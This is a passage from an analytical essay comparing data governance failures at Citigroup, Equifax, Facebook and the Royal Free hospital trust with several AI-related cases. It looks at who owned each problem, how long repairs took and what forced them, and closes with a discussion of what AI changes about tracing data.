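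Almost four years later, the bank had missed deadlines for the work. In July 2024 the OCC (2024) fined it a further $75 million and amended the order to require the bank to devote enough resources to the work. The same day, the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the parent company $60.6 million for insufficient progress on data quality.

The OCC's *Order Terminating the Amendment to the Consent Order* (2025) removed the 2024 amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in force. Citi (2025) announced that most of its programmes were at or close to their intended state. Almazora, partly relaying a Reuters report, says the bank's internal auditors later rejected some of its work on tracing data. By October 2026, the chief executive, Jane Fraser, said about 90% of the required work was complete. At the average pace since 2020, the rest would take another eight months.

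*Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026), also citing Reuters, reports that the bank hopes to submit its internal audit to regulators by the first quarter of 2027. Both regulators must then agree to lift their orders. The auditors' rejection delayed the bank, but it is a good sign, because an audit that approved everything would be of little use.

The three penalties total $535.6 million, about nine days of profit at Citigroup's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The bank spent $3.3 billion on its wider transformation programme in 2025 alone. That programme covers more than data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the fines by themselves probably wouldn't have justified the expense. Limits on acquisitions and the OCC's power to demand new managers must have mattered too.

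A new error in 2026 shows that problems can return. Butcher, in *This could be good news for Citi people*, relays a Reuters report that Citigroup had understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold. The error reportedly involved an internal model used in place of an approved one. Citigroup said that it had added capital and that the unit had always met the legal minimum. Butcher also notes that the bank has been cutting jobs in areas such as risk and regulatory reporting as work on the 2020 order nears its end.

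### Equifax's unpatched website

On 8 March 2017 the US government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. The next day Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers got in through that website in May and stayed for 76 days.

Equifax had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of theft, but it needed a valid digital certificate to read the traffic. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the certificate had been expired for 19 months when staff renewed it in July. They noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. The company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important systems.

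The Equifax breach affected 148 million people, or 56% of American adults. The GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), which gives an earlier figure of at least 145.5 million, lists four main factors that Equifax found in its own investigation. Staff failed to identify the vulnerable website and to detect the attack, and the company did not separate its databases well enough. The fourth factor was poor data governance. For example, Equifax had stored usernames and passwords without encryption, which the attackers found and used to open more databases.

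The committee's Republican staff, who wrote the congressional report on the Equifax breach, called the breach entirely preventable. They found no clear lines of authority in IT management, and a gap between writing policies and carrying them out. One cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, was that the head of security reported to the chief legal officer, while the staff who ran the computer systems reported to the chief information officer.

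Having the head of security report to someone outside IT may deserve less blame than it got, because it lets that person criticise the IT department more freely. It fails if each side thinks the other is checking that the work is done. Equifax had a 48-hour deadline for installing the patch, but apparently nobody had the job of checking after the deadline which systems still lacked it.

The expired certificate also doesn't fit well with the idea that companies delay because they have calculated the benefits. Renewing a certificate costs very little, and Equifax had already paid for the device. As with Paradox.ai's forgotten test account, the most likely explanation is that nobody was responsible for noticing.

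After the Equifax breach, the IRS ended one of its contracts with the company, and other federal customers tightened their terms for reporting breaches. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities.

### Facebook's promises about data

Facebook couldn't follow personal data through its own systems. In April 2022 the news site Motherboard published a document that privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division had written the year before. The engineers compared the data to ink poured into a lake. They warned that they had too little control over how the company's systems used data to confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

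The GDPR requires a company to state the purposes for which it collects personal data and generally keep to them. Suppose Facebook promised not to choose advertisements using phone numbers that people gave for account security. If a system combined those numbers with others and passed them to dozens of other systems, Facebook could not be sure whether it had kept its promise.

Facebook replied, fairly, that the document did not describe its many processes for complying with privacy law, and so did not prove that the company had broken the law. Engineers who want a bigger budget also have a reason to describe a problem in strong terms. But the document is unusually good evidence of what people inside the company knew, since they did not write it for the public.

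Responsibility was divided too. At a 2022 court hearing reported by The Intercept, a Facebook engineer said that no single person could say where the company kept all the data on a user. Many teams would each have had to report on their own systems.

The engineers expected the repair to take several years. In August 2024 Meta, formerly Facebook, described software that labels data with its permitted purposes and blocks uses that conflict with them. The description comes from Meta's own engineers, so it shows that such controls are possible at a very large company but not how completely they work.

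### Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free hospital trust in London had a simpler problem. From late 2015 it gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury.

In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had argued that it was sharing the records for patients' direct care, but testing an app is a different purpose. It had not told patients enough, and most would not have expected their records to go to DeepMind. The ICO also doubted that a test needed so many records. The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data.

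The ICO held the trust responsible because the trust was the data controller and DeepMind was its processor. The ICO imposed no fine and let the trust keep using Streams, but the trust agreed to establish a proper legal basis, complete a new assessment and pay for an outside audit. In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the trust had done so. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the rules on patient data were.

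Although an AI company built it, Streams used a fixed formula from the National Health Service and no machine learning, so the failure had nothing to do with what a model can memorise or infer. The trust used its records for a new purpose without checking whether it was allowed to. The electricity company would be doing the same if it fine-tuned a model on old complaints without checking.

### How long repairs took and what forced them

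The table compares these failures with three of the AI cases.

| Case | Was there a rule? | Was there an owner? | Was there an inventory? | Time to repair | What forced the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest banks | Yes, since 2013 | Often unclear | Incomplete | Unfinished ten years after the deadline | Supervisors, mostly by letter |
| Citigroup | Yes | Roles unclear | Data tracing incomplete | Six years so far | Orders, penalties and limits on acquisitions |
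| Equifax | Yes, with a 48-hour deadline | Split between security and IT | Incomplete | 19 months for the certificate | The breach, then customers and a settlement |
| Facebook | Yes | Split among many teams | No full map of data use | Several years | Privacy law and regulators |
| Royal Free | Yes | Yes, the trust | Probably, for the shared records | Two years from the ICO's finding | The regulator |
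| Australian Taxation Office | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, one senior official | A list without purposes or data | Missing assessments not reported complete | An audit |
| Victorian child protection | General rules only | Unclear | Records of visits but not of content | One year from the report to the order | The regulator |
| McDonald's chatbot | Yes | Apparently not for the old account | Apparently not for the old account | Six years open, then closed within a day | Outside researchers |

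The AI cases look much like the others. Nearly every organisation had a rule that covered the failure, and most lacked a complete list of the data or systems involved. Someone outside the organisation usually forced it to fix the problem.

How long a repair took depended mainly on the kind of work. Staff could renew a certificate or close an account in minutes once they knew about the problem. The Royal Free needed two years for legal documents and an audit. Tracing data through old systems took Citigroup and other banks far longer, even with large budgets and regulators asking about progress.

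The electricity company could expect a similar range. It could probably correct the permissions in its assistant's search index within weeks. To learn which systems have received copies of a complaint since 2018, it would need the kind of tracing that banks still find difficult, although its business is smaller and simpler than a bank's.

The comparison also suggests that naming an owner is not enough. The Royal Free was clearly responsible for its patients' records, and the Australian tax office had a senior official in charge of its data ethics rule. Naming an owner helps most when the problem is a forgotten account or certificate, and much less when the owner has decided that other work is more urgent.

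### What is new about AI

Facebook's engineers could at least try to label the data in their systems, because it still existed as records. A model's weights contain no separate record to label, so even a company that spends six years tracing its data may be unable to trace it further once a model has been trained on it.

Employees can also create the problem by themselves. Banks' own IT departments had built or bought most of the systems that the banks struggled to trace, so a patient investigator could find them. Ontario's staff, by contrast, visited about 400 AI websites in five months. Employees have copied data into private spreadsheets for decades, but those spreadsheets usually stay on the employer's computers, unlike text pasted into a public chatbot.

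AI products also change faster than the systems in the older cases, which matters because new systems add to the work. Suppose a company has 300 systems whose data it has never traced, and can trace 60 a year. If it adds no more, it will finish in five years. If it adds *a* untraced systems a year, the time in years is:

300 / (60 − a)

If the company adds 20 systems a year, the work takes seven and a half years. At 40 a year it takes 15 years, and at 60 it is never finished. The Basel Committee found something similar at banks, where new business and wider programmes kept moving the completion date. AI makes it easy to add systems, so the company would do well to trace each new one before using it, even if the old ones have to wait.

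AI agents can act on bad data before anyone checks it, and human approval doesn't always catch mistakes. Three people approved Citigroup's mistaken payment to Revlon's creditors because a confusing screen led them to think most of the money would stay inside the bank. An agent might make such a mistake less often than a tired employee, but if it misread an instruction, it could repeat the error across thousands of accounts before anyone noticed. A limit on the total it can pay in a day would therefore probably be more useful than another approval.

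Only the first of these changes makes some repairs impossible with present methods. The others mostly add places to check and leave less time to check them.

### The trouble with famous failures

Like IBM's study of breached organisations, this comparison mostly leaves out companies that avoided trouble. Nobody investigates a credit bureau that renews its certificates on time, so the number of well-run companies with the same faults is unknown.

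Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have a head of security who does not report to the head of IT, and that every company has a 2% chance of a serious breach, whatever its structure. About 20 companies will have a breach, including about six of those 300. Investigators could write six convincing reports that blame the reporting structure, although it made no difference. The congressional staff read more than 122,000 pages about Equifax, and anyone who reads that much about a large company will find confused responsibilities.

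The review of BCBS 239 is much better evidence, because the Basel Committee covered banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, and did not choose them for having failed. But these banks are some of the most complicated companies in the world, with subsidiaries in dozens of countries, so their repair times are weak evidence of how long a school or a medium-sized electricity company would need.

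The repair times have other weaknesses. They start at different points, such as a deadline, a regulator's order or the day a certificate expired. Citigroup and most of the other banks have not finished, so their final times will be longer than those shown. Quick repairs may also leave no public record. If an Equifax employee had noticed the expired certificate after a week and renewed it, the lapse would not be in the table. Because such repairs are missing, the table probably exaggerates how often outsiders have to force a repair.

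A fairer test would follow the same organisations from their governance of older data to their governance of data used by AI. Bank supervisors have rated 31 banks on each principle, and only they can make this comparison for banks at present, because the Basel Committee does not publish the ratings of individual banks. They could count how many of each bank's AI systems lack an approved purpose, a named owner or working access controls, and compare banks of similar size that use similar amounts of AI. If the banks with the worst ratings in 2022 have the most such faults now, weak data governance in general probably explains much of the gap. If the ratings are unrelated to the faults, AI has probably brought problems that good governance of older data doesn't solve.
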